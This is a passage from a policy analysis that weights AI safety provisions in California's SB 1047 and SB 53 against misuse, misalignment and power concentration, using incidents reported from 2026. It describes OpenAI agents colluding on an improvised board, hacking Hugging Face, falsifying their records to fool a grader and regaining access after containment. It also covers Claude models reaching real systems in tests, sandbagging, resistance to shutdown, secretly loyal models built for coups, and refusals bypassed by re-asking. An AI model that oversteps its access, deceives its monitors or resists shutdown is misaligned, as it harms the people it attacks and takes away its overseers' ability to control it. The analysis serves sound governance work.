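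The trial is a good reason to lower the estimated risk from misuse and the value of any law aimed at misuse. It has less effect on the weights given to individual provisions, though it counts somewhat against testing, because a law can require tests without getting good ones. A developer that relied on written tests might have judged o3 dangerous to give to novices, while an eight-week laboratory trial would have suggested otherwise. Written tests could also understate the danger if a later model proves far more useful in practice than its scores suggest. This uncertainty is one reason to give testing a weight of 40 instead of 60, and to give audits their own share.

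### If anyone can download a similar model

Open-weight models are a harder problem for this ranking because anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and run it on a private machine. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes such use as "outside any regulatory regime". If these models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, an attacker refused by a closed model can wait for an open one with similar capabilities.

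In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of older closed models. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released just under seven months earlier. The gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months for most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of the short tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. A long simulated attack cost roughly $85 on the closed models and an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2. AISI warns against drawing conclusions from these results about other capabilities, so the gap in biology could be longer or shorter.

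A rough calculation shows how strong the objection is. Suppose testing leads closed developers to block all the extra biological risk in the forecasting study, 0.95 percentage points a year (1.25% minus 0.3%), but an equally capable open model appears four to seven months later and undoes the benefit. Testing would then have prevented about 0.3 to 0.55 points of risk in total. That equals one to two years of the baseline risk, which is worth preventing, but it is only 3% to 6% of the extra risk that would build up over ten years.

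That figure counts only the attacks that would have happened during the wait. Delay is worth more if defenders use the time to prepare. AISI calls the gap a "preparation time" in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same capability without safeguards. Software companies can find and fix weaknesses. In biology, if a government learned from a developer's tests that such a capability was coming, it could make DNA screening mandatory before the open version arrived, and that protection would last after the gap closed. The tests would be useful as a warning even if the developer's own safeguards failed. This benefit depends on the results reaching people who can act on them, and four months is very little time to pass a law.

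The argument also changes when the developer being tested plans to publish the weights itself. AISI points out that after such a release, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Testing before publication is then the last chance to prevent misuse, so a duty to test is worth more for that developer than for one selling access to a closed model. But GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro come from Chinese companies, and California would have trouble enforcing its rules on them.

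A scorer who accepts all of the objection should therefore give SB 1047 a lower absolute value against misuse, perhaps much lower. The ranking of the provisions stays the same, because open weights weaken shutdown and incident reporting at least as much as they weaken testing. A developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers or report incidents it can't see.

### Illustrative weights

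These weights use SB 1047 as the baseline text and assume a scorer who worries about biological and cyber misuse by states, organised groups and lone attackers. They are judgements that still need to be checked against expert ratings of safety measures for each risk area.

| Provision | Weight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | 40 | Acts before the attacker has the model, and carries the ban on unreasonably risky releases |
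| Compute reporting | 20 | Can reveal people training powerful models outside the known companies |
| Independent audit | 15 | Makes it harder to skip tests or neglect security |
| Incident reporting | 15 | Can warn others while an attacker is still preparing |
| Shutdown capability | 5 | Stops attacks that run on the developer's own copies |
| Whistleblower protections | 5 | Can expose test results that managers ignored |

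The weight for compute reporting is the least certain of these. A scorer with Righetti's lone attacker in mind might cut it from 20 to 5 and raise testing from 40 to 55. A scorer concerned mostly with cyberattacks might instead take 10 points from compute reporting and split them between shutdown and incident reporting, because a developer can still turn off a hosted model that is carrying out an attack.

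## Weighting provisions when the main worry is misaligned AI

A scorer who mainly fears misalignment sees the model itself as the threat, and the model is inside the company from the first day of training, so the most important feature of a provision is how early it takes effect. A duty that begins at public release can do a lot against outside attackers and still miss the months before release, when a misaligned model might do its worst damage.

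### From training to loss of control

Misalignment begins when training gives a model an aim or habit that its developers did not intend. Most such habits are harmless. The fear of a takeover rests on the argument, called instrumental convergence, that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system that can plan has a reason to acquire them and to stop people from switching it off.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend this argument for future AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. Critics object that extreme power-seeking has drawbacks, and that a system might reach its goal more easily by other means. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that the drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than its opponents, and that it could seek power and use other means at the same time. Critics also say that such a system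 may run on a bundle of habits, each suited to a particular situation, with no overall goal to maximize. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that planning is too useful for a highly capable system to lack it. They claim only that the argument is credible, and think that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

A misaligned model might also fake good behaviour to pass its tests. Jha and colleagues add that a model with a better understanding of its situation may be better at deliberately underperforming in evaluations.

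SB 1047 and SB 53 impose duties at different points on this path. The table leaves out audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections because these don't depend on the stage a model has reached.

| Stage | What could go wrong | New duty under SB 1047 | New duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model acquires an unintended aim | Shutdown capability, compute reporting | None |
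| Evaluation | The model breaks out of the test or hides what it can do | None | None |
| Internal use | The model does the company's work and helps build its successor | Testing | Review under the developer's own framework, and regular summaries of any risk assessments |
| Release | Outsiders get access | Testing, unless internal use came first | Public report on the tests |

Neither bill adds a duty at the evaluation stage, which is where the incidents of 2026 happened.

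### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack, in a test environment meant to be sealed off from the internet and with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model that the company never planned to release. Agents that were stuck on tasks, some of which were impossible, looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that similar attempts had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and that the training had reinforced them.

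Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had traded messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report supplies the dates needed to check each provision:

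| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for others |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the agents, but on-call staff advise that stopping the run isn't required |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and takes it offline |
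| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack |
| 19–20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI links its agents to the attack and begins containment |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work involving that family of models |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

If SB 1047 had become law as passed, the research model would probably have been big enough to fall under it, since OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models.

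Pre-deployment testing would have done nothing before the attack, because SB 1047 exempted work that served only to train or evaluate a model, and the attack happened during an evaluation. A test of the finished product might also have missed the problem. OpenAI later tested how readily its models would break into infrastructure during this kind of evaluation, and found that the tendency could drop more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. A safety report written for release would have described that version, which was much less prone to break-ins.

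The shutdown duty would have applied earliest, before training began. The developer would have had to publish its conditions for a shutdown, so the on-call staff on 27 June would have had a rule to consult. That rule may not have covered agents passing notes, because the developer writes the conditions. The duty would also have given OpenAI a legal reason to know where every copy was running. As it was, nine days passed between the first containment measures and the discovery of the last version.

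The value of incident reporting depends on when the 72-hour clock starts. If it had started with the sighting in late May, the state would have received a report about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If it had started with the 27 June alert, the report would have come eleven days before the attack, and if it had started on 5 July, three days before. But SB 1047 counted an event as a reportable incident only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe, and staff who saw no need to stop the run would hardly have judged that these events did. The state would most likely have received a report on 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public.

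SB 53 was in force throughout the attack but did not cover it, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener called that a mistake. Nobody was hurt, so most of the law's categories of reportable incident do not apply. The deception category comes closest to applying. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own records because they believed an automated grader would read them. It is debatable whether fooling a grader counts as getting around the developer's monitoring, and whether it raised the risk of a catastrophe enough to require a report. Even a timely report would not have warned Hugging Face directly. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain these reports through records requests, and that the version legislators and the governor receive may omit anything the company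 calls a trade secret.

SB 53's summaries of risks from internal use would also have been too slow. Two months passed between the first message and the attack, so the whole sequence could have fallen between two quarterly summaries. It is unclear whether training or evaluating a model counts as internal use.

SB 1047's yearly audits would have started in 2026. The agents returned to the internet on 8 July, about six weeks after the sighting in late May, so an audit at a random time of year had roughly a one-in-eight chance of falling in between. An earlier audit could have achieved more if the auditor had checked which activities the company monitored. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than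 a day before the breach.

An auditor with legal powers could also have examined more afterwards than METR's investigators did. They spent six days on site and took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they flagged redactions that mattered to their conclusions. The earlier behaviour in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. The last two are much of what an auditor of a company's controls would check. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

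An auditor can't take a misaligned system's records at face value, so any such audit has a weakness that matters more for misalignment than for misuse. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI tools that were often unreliable to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated.

SB 53's whistleblower protections were also available, and somebody who saw the messages in May could have used the company's anonymous channel. But OpenAI describes a failure of escalation, which protection from retaliation doesn't fix on its own. One team saw the activity, while the leaders who handled the July response did not understand what it meant.

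Compute reporting would have added nothing, because the state did not need help finding OpenAI.

### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model under test gained unauthorized access to a real organisation's systems. A setup error had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic began the review and stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, had identified the three cases by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

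Here too, the breaches took place during evaluations, which SB 1047's testing duty did not cover. The shutdown took less than a day once the company knew, but that was three months after the earliest breach. A 72-hour report would have reached the state by about 27 July, when Anthropic was already telling the victims and three days before it told the public, though it is doubtful that either law required one. The worst case exposed login details and several hundred database rows, far short of a catastrophe. Whistleblower protections could not have helped because nobody inside Anthropic knew about the connection. Compute reporting was again irrelevant.

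The value of an audit would have depended on its method. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found the breaches in six of them. An auditor who read 1,000 runs picked at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one. Asking Anthropic and its testing contractor to prove that the machines were offline would have taken less effort and been much more likely to work.

These breaches are weaker evidence of misalignment than those at OpenAI. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure, since the models had good reason to believe that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models did continue after recognising that its target was real, but the newest stopped. At OpenAI, many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, though they were mostly trying to pass a test. None of this shows a system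 seeking power for its own sake, but the incidents do show that two leading developers took weeks or months to find out what their own models had done.

### Should the law require a shutdown capability?

California dropped the duty from its law, but a scorer who fears misalignment has good reason to want it restored. It is the only one of the six provisions that addresses a model already misbehaving inside the company. It also requires the developer to decide in advance when to stop, before a run has a budget and a launch date.

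OpenAI's response to the attack suggests that the duty is workable. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the long term, it wants shutdowns in severe cases to happen without a human decision. But OpenAI can relax these rules at any time, and its competitors don't have to adopt them. It reports that pausing training and tightening security brought significant costs and delays to its research, so competition will push companies to avoid such measures.

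Limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control answered the objection about open weights, but it also excluded escaped copies, which a person worried about misalignment would most want to stop. The June 2024 draft partly addressed this gap. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train a covered model. This would have let someone other than the developer cut off a model's computing resources, but it would not have stopped an escaped copy running on smaller machines.

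A shutdown duty also assumes that the developer notices the problem in time. OpenAI let the run continue in June, and Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. So a duty to be able to stop a model is worth much less without a duty to monitor it. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now supports something like a monitoring duty. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. The proposal targets conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That fits the Hugging Face attack but may be too narrow for a model that does its damage inside the company.

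Finally, a capable system might resist being stopped. After OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that agents had taken over, other agents regained internet access through it almost at once. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI still stopped them, but if instrumental convergence is right, a more capable system would have a reason to prevent that, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere before anyone looked.

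This objection reduces the duty's value but doesn't eliminate it. A shutdown capability is most useful against systems that can do real damage but can't yet defeat a prepared operator, and the models of 2026 seem to be in that range. A scorer who expects AI to pass through that range in a few weeks should give the duty much less weight.

### Ranking provisions that may hardly help

Some of the people who fear misalignment most think laws like SB 1047 would do very little. None of the six provisions requires a company to know how to align a powerful system before training one. Tests may also miss a model's hidden aim. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that once a sufficiently powerful model with the goal of disempowering humanity is released, society will by assumption be unable to constrain it. They think rules could help more if humanity loses control gradually, so a scorer's opinion of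 these laws may depend on how sudden a takeover the scorer imagines.

KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws asked the leading developers in September to negotiate a shared framework for pacing AI development, with outside verification. The lawmakers wrote that the technology would probably advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want the pact to replace legislation.

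Someone who thinks a bill would barely reduce the risk from misaligned AI can still rank its provisions. A scorer who thinks SB 1047 would have cut the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.8% may choose the same weights as one who thinks the reduction would have been ten times as large, and their retention scores will then match. The ranking helps both of them decide which duty to fight for when a legislature will keep only one or two.

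### Where the misuse view pulls the other way

The misuse and misalignment rankings differ mostly in degree, but the two views can also lead to opposite requirements for the same model. Alignment techniques make an AI system do what the people in charge of it want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without these techniques, because nobody could steer the system through a long plan. Better techniques therefore reduce the danger of a takeover but also make the system a more reliable tool for a malicious user or developer.

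Concerns about misuse and misalignment conflict most clearly over corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or stop a system. A model that accepts any correction will also accept a new and harmful purpose, so one that resists misuse, even by its own operators, is safer in the wrong hands. But to someone who fears misalignment, a powerful system that decides when to disobey is close to the danger they want to prevent.

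Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a tradeoff rather than a strict dilemma, since a system can be partly aligned and some techniques may reduce one danger without increasing the other. They are more hopeful about governance than about technical work. They think outside risk assessments before deployment, mandatory reporting of safety arguments and checks on customers of computing providers could be "uniform improvements", which lower at least one of the two risks without raising the other. Audits, testing and compute reporting serve much the same purposes, so the two groups should usually agree that these provisions deserve positive weight and differ only on how much.

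Testing is a partial exception, as the 2026 incidents showed. Developers turn off a model's safeguards to measure how much it could help an attacker, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were doing this when their models reached outside systems. A law that requires more of these tests without requiring secure places to run them satisfies a scorer worried about misuse, but it also creates more chances for the kind of accident that concerns a scorer worried about misaligned AI.

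### Illustrative weights

| Provision | Weight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | 25 | Applies from the start of training and can stop a model that is already misbehaving |
| Pre-deployment testing | 20 | Comes before internal use, but a model may hide its aims and the test itself can be dangerous |
| Independent audit | 20 | Can check monitoring and containment inside the company |
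| Incident reporting | 15 | Turns near misses into evidence that other developers and the state can use |
| Whistleblower protections | 15 | Staff are often the only people who can see a model misbehave before release |
| Compute reporting | 5 | The likeliest source of the danger is a developer the state already knows |

Testing had a weight of 40 against misuse, and shutdown capability and whistleblower protections had 5 each. Incident reporting has a weight of 15 on both lists, but that is three-quarters of testing's weight here, compared with three-eighths for misuse. There is a case for giving incident reporting more weight. One of METR's investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If more capable systems leave fewer visible traces, reports on the failures people can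 still see are more valuable now than they will be later.

The 25 points for shutdown capability are the easiest weight here to dispute. They rest on the assumptions that the company monitors its models, which SB 1047 did not explicitly require, and that the models can't yet resist being shut down. A scorer who doubts either assumption could move 15 of those points to audits, which can at least show whether the company does this monitoring.

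## Weighting provisions when the main worry is concentration of power

The weights for misuse and misalignment are based on the assumption that the people who run an AI company mostly want its safeguards to work. Somebody who fears concentration of power has to drop that assumption, because the danger could be the chief executive who reads the test results or the government that enforces the law. A provision is therefore worth most if it still works when the people in charge want it to fail.

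### How AI could replace a coup's supporters

A coup normally needs a lot of people. Soldiers have to follow illegal orders and officials have to keep working for the new rulers, and any of them can refuse or warn someone. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI systems more capable than humans could do these jobs instead. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

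- A head of government or a military commander replaces human staff with AI systems that obey nobody else. Barak's story of agencies run by AI that would never leak or resign is a case of this.
- The leaders of an AI company build systems that are secretly loyal to them. Military robots, for example, could pass the army's security tests and later carry out a coup. If AI systems help to build their successors, one generation could pass the loyalty on to the next.
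- A few executives or officials keep the most capable systems to themselves. They use the systems' skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to gain power until they can take over.

Nobody has attempted such a coup, and the argument depends on AI good enough to do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers. A scorer who doubts that such AI will exist soon can give the threat a low probability and still rank the provisions by how well they address it.

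Davidson and colleagues propose countermeasures for both developers and governments. Developers should:

- write rules against helping with a coup into the documents that define how their models behave, and into their government contracts
- let several independent groups test whether the models follow those rules
- check models, training data and training code for secret loyalties
- make security strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with a model or getting a version without safeguards
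- share information about what their models can do and how they use their computing power
- give several independent bodies access to their most capable systems

Davidson and colleagues advise governments to require these measures through laws and contracts, and to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that nobody commands enough of it to stage a coup. They advise against merging AI development into one national project unless other risks make that necessary.

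SB 1047 and SB 53 require very little of this. The closest match in SB 53 is the requirement that a large developer's published framework describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfers, including by insiders. That requirement doesn't cover changes the chief executive has approved, because those are authorized.

### Safeguards that the owner can switch off

The same problem affects most of the technical work on misuse. Some AI safety researchers distinguish two kinds of misuse. AI can give weak people, such as terrorists, the power to do great harm, and it can give people who are already powerful much more power over everybody else. Developers can address the first kind by training models to refuse dangerous requests or by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. These measures do nothing against the people who run the developer, because they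 can order a version without them. Better protection against theft doesn't help either if the person misusing the model is authorized to use it.

Others reply that refusals still hinder an executive, because if the ordinary model won't help with a takeover, the executive has to use an unfiltered one, and a company can restrict and log access to those. This is a fair point, but it only works if the restrictions bind the executive and somebody else reads the log. Unfiltered versions are also in regular use, since OpenAI and Anthropic both switch off safeguards to test how well their models can hack. And a government could lawfully take control of the developer, or use its models for surveillance that no filter would flag.

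### Why staff matter most

Most of SB 1047's provisions rely on the company's leaders to carry them out. The leaders run the tests, hire the auditor, control the shutdown and file the incident reports. If they are planning to seize power, they can falsify or omit whatever would expose them. Employees can report what the leaders hide. The leaders would need help from some of them, such as an engineer to train a secret loyalty into a model. Others, such as a security officer, might notice what an executive is doing with an unfiltered model.

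The value of whistleblower protections depends on how many people a plot needs. Suppose it needs 20 employees, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If legal protection doubles each person's chance to 10%, the figure rises to 88%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only three people, the same protection raises the chance from 14% to 27%. Whistleblower protections are thus most useful while companies still need many people, and they lose much of their value as AI takes over the research.

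Employees do come forward, but they can risk a great deal by doing so. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement never to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter saying that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. Much of what leads up to a seizure of power could also be legal.

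### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 added a second level of protection to California's general whistleblower law, which covers employees in every industry:

| | Risk staff | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| What they may report | Law-breaking, plus a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Law-breaking, including breaches of SB 53 |
| To whom | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate; law-breaking also to other agencies | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
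| Remedies | Lawsuit, temporary court orders, reversed burden of proof | Much the same, under the general law |

Contractors get neither level of protection, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal assessment by the Institute for Law & AI. The institute thinks SB 53 greatly increased the number of safety problems that employees can report. Any employee can now tell the authorities that a developer has hidden an incident, misled the public about its safety framework or failed to follow it.

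Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" are protected when they report a danger where nobody has broken the law. The institute considers this definition ambiguous. It could include everyone who works on information security or only the team that handles catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and until then an engineer outside the safety team can't be sure of protection.

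For someone who fears a coup, the larger gap is in what these employees may report. The danger must reach SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. As the institute notes, this leaves out crimes that a human directs the model to commit, however large. That would exclude an executive ordering a model to break into an army's command network. A takeover without mass violence would probably fall below the casualty and damage threshold.

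A secret loyalty might fit the third category, because robots that turned against the army would be evading their user's control. The engineer who found it would still need reasonable cause to expect harm on the scale the law requires. SB 1047 would have given that engineer a stronger case, because its list of critical harms also included other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

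Plotting a coup is a crime, so general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports one with reasonable cause to believe it is under way. Reports about earlier steps are harder to protect. SB 53 doesn't forbid a company to train a model that favours its owner, so a report about this would be protected mainly if the company had promised otherwise in its framework or lied about it.

The limits on who can receive protected reports are also a problem when the suspects are powerful. SB 53 doesn't expressly protect disclosure to the press or the public, even in an emergency. It excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and it gives way where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. California's Attorney General may share employees' reports with the federal government, which is a problem if they concern the federal government itself. But the Attorney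 General is a state official, and it is an advantage that no president can dismiss them. New York's Attorney General has gone further and set up a secure portal for confidential reports from AI workers, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*.

A company's officers and directors receive the anonymous reports every quarter, except for anyone a report accuses. The reports could alert an honest board to a dishonest chief executive, but they could also alert plotters the employee didn't know about. The institute warns that companies can probably work out who sent an anonymous report, and SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid them from trying.

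The court remedies for retaliation are stronger than the fines. A court can order a developer to suspend its retaliation while a case continues, must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees, and can make the developer pay the employee's legal fees. The order stays in force during an appeal. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A $10,000 fine is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, so most of the deterrent comes from the risk of a lawsuit.

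### Did the late amendments gut the protections?

San Francisco Public Press, a local newsroom, judged the protections much more harshly than the institute did. In December 2025 it reported that amendments made between 2 and 5 September had limited them to employees in safety roles, when they had previously covered any employee, contractor, board member or officer. It also found that SB 53 protects fewer workers, in narrower circumstances, than federal laws for aviation, cars and railways. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended a limit. He told the newspaper that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly, and that AI companies had legitimate concerns about trade secrets.

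The newspaper is right about contractors and board members, but it goes too far in saying that SB 53 protects people only after harm has occurred. The statute protects risk staff who report a danger they reasonably believe exists, and any employee who reports a breach of the law, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The newspaper seems to have applied the definition of a reportable incident, which usually requires harm, to the whistleblower rules. Tracy Rosenberg, a privacy campaigner it quotes, says that whistleblowers would need to prove the scale of the coming damage, but the law requires only reasonable cause. Her practical worry is still sound, and the institute shares it. Few people can estimate whether a new kind of risk threatens 49 lives or 51, so some will stay silent.

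The retained share of 0.8 for whistleblower protections reflects how well SB 53 kept the general design. A scorer who fears concentration of power could justify 0.5, because contractors and human-directed harms matter more in this threat model. With a weight of 45, that change would lower the retention score by 13.5 points.

Congress is considering a broader version, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

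### Provisions that do harm

Negative weights matter more here than under the other two threat models, because a rule against misuse can strengthen whoever enforces it. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of a misuse catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points but raises the chance of an illegitimate seizure of power by 0.2 points. A scorer who counts only seizures of power would give it a negative weight, while one who counts both dangers would credit it with a net reduction of 0.3 points.

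Licensing requires developers to get the government's permission to train powerful models, which lets the government keep reckless companies out. But fewer companies will then be able to match or expose a rival that is planning to seize power, and the government can threaten to withdraw the licence of any company that won't cooperate.

Keeping model weights secret stops terrorists from downloading a model and removing its safeguards, but it can also leave a handful of insiders as the only people with access to the unfiltered version. Davidson and colleagues want security that also binds executives, and access for several independent bodies, rather than published weights. These measures would reduce the insiders' advantage without giving everyone else dangerous capabilities.

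People disagree most sharply about giving the government power to halt models. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in 2026, would let only the Commerce Department halt a model, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that an order would expire after 45 days and that the government would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work. He thinks these limits make the power far too hard to use. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that other safety advocates were also angry and that Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

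To someone who fears a government takeover, the judge and the expiry date are the best parts of the draft. A president who could halt any model at will could shut down a company that refused to build systems loyal to the president, or one whose models the opposition relied on. But the draft would also bar the states from halting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Only the federal executive could then use the power, and it would not use it to stop a takeover it was part of.

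The main reply is that the unchecked spread of capable models would be worse. Few people are ever in a position to stage a coup, but anyone can download a published model. In Righetti's model, help from AI multiplies the number of people able to engineer a virus by about eleven. Publishing weights is also irreversible, whereas a legislature can repeal a licensing law.

This reply is strong for biological weapons, where one successful attacker could be enough. It is weaker against a government that has already used its powers to entrench itself, because such a government can also prevent the repeal. Which risk is larger depends on probabilities that can't be determined from the law's text. Someone who gives licensing a negative weight when considering only concentration of power may still support it after also considering misuse.

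### Are the threat models really separate?

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI systems become more independent, misusing one will increasingly mean giving it a goal and letting it work, and what happens next may look the same as if the system had chosen the goal itself. The technical defences overlap too. Software that watches for misbehaving models can also watch for malicious users, and finding a hidden aim is much like finding a planted backdoor.

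Ngo thinks the size of the actor matters more. The risk of terrorists getting a biological weapon is an argument against releasing models openly. But states have built many of the worst biological weapons, and they will have capable AI either way. Open models could help people defend against states, which reverses the conclusion. He suggests thinking in terms of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately. Small coalitions are a danger when AI is widely available, and large ones are a danger when a few organisations control it.

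His objection exposes a weakness in the misuse weights, which cover both states and lone attackers. Compute reporting had a weight of 20 under misuse, but only 5 for a scorer worried about lone attackers, so the weight depended on the size of the actor even within one threat model. A scorer who uses the three categories should therefore write down which actors each one includes. Otherwise, a state's biological weapons programme could count as misuse for one scorer and as concentration of power for another.

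A single event can also fall into more than one category. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make a takeover by misaligned AI much easier, because they would have to trust the AI systems and could not easily use humans to keep those systems in check. If so, people who fear misaligned AI have an extra reason to value whistleblowers.

Ngo says it is usually unnecessary to know whether humans or AI systems are in charge of a coalition. The weights for audits and incident reporting support this view, differing by at most five points between misalignment and concentration of power. The shutdown duty is an exception. It is valuable if a model is acting against its developer's leaders but nearly worthless if the model is acting for them, because they control whether it is shut down.

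### Illustrative weights

These weights again use SB 1047 as the baseline text. They assume a scorer who is roughly as worried about company leaders as about governments.

| Provision | Weight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protections | 45 | Work even when the company's leaders are the danger |
| Independent audit | 20 | Brings outsiders with access to unredacted records into the company |
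| Incident reporting | 20 | Creates a record outside the company, and makes concealment a breach that staff can report |
| Compute reporting | 10 | Can reveal a large training run by a group that hides it from others |
| Pre-deployment testing | 5 | Looks mainly for dangers from users, and the leaders control the tests |
| Shutdown capability | 0 | The people who might seize power decide when to use it |

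The shutdown provision gets a weight of 0 instead of a negative one because SB 1047 would have left control of shutdown with the developer, which could already turn off its own copies of the model. A scorer might make the weight negative if hospitals, banks or the army came to depend on one company's models, since the ability to turn them all off would then be a source of power.

Compute reporting could also have negative value, because it gives the state a list of everyone training large models, which would help a government that wanted to control them. A scorer who mainly fears the government could move all of compute reporting's 10 points to audits, provided the auditor doesn't answer to the state. A scorer who mainly fears company leaders should worry more about the auditor's independence from the developer, which would have hired and paid the auditor under SB 1047, and could move some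 of the audit points to whistleblower protections.

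## Adjusting the weights for when the danger is expected

The weights for misuse, misalignment and power concentration all use SB 1047 as the baseline, and that bill's yearly audits would have begun in 2026. Duties under other laws start later, so the scorer has to adjust each weight for the date.

The correction multiplies each weight by *s*, the share of the remaining risk that the scorer expects after the provision takes effect. If a provision has a weight of 20 and the scorer expects 70% of the risk to fall after its starting date, it counts as 14. The retention score becomes:

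R = (w₁s₁r₁ + w₂s₂r₂ + … + wₙsₙrₙ) / (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ)

Here *w* must be the provision's value if it applied from the first day. Otherwise, a scorer who has already scored audits lower because they start late would count the delay twice.

### Two scorers with different timelines

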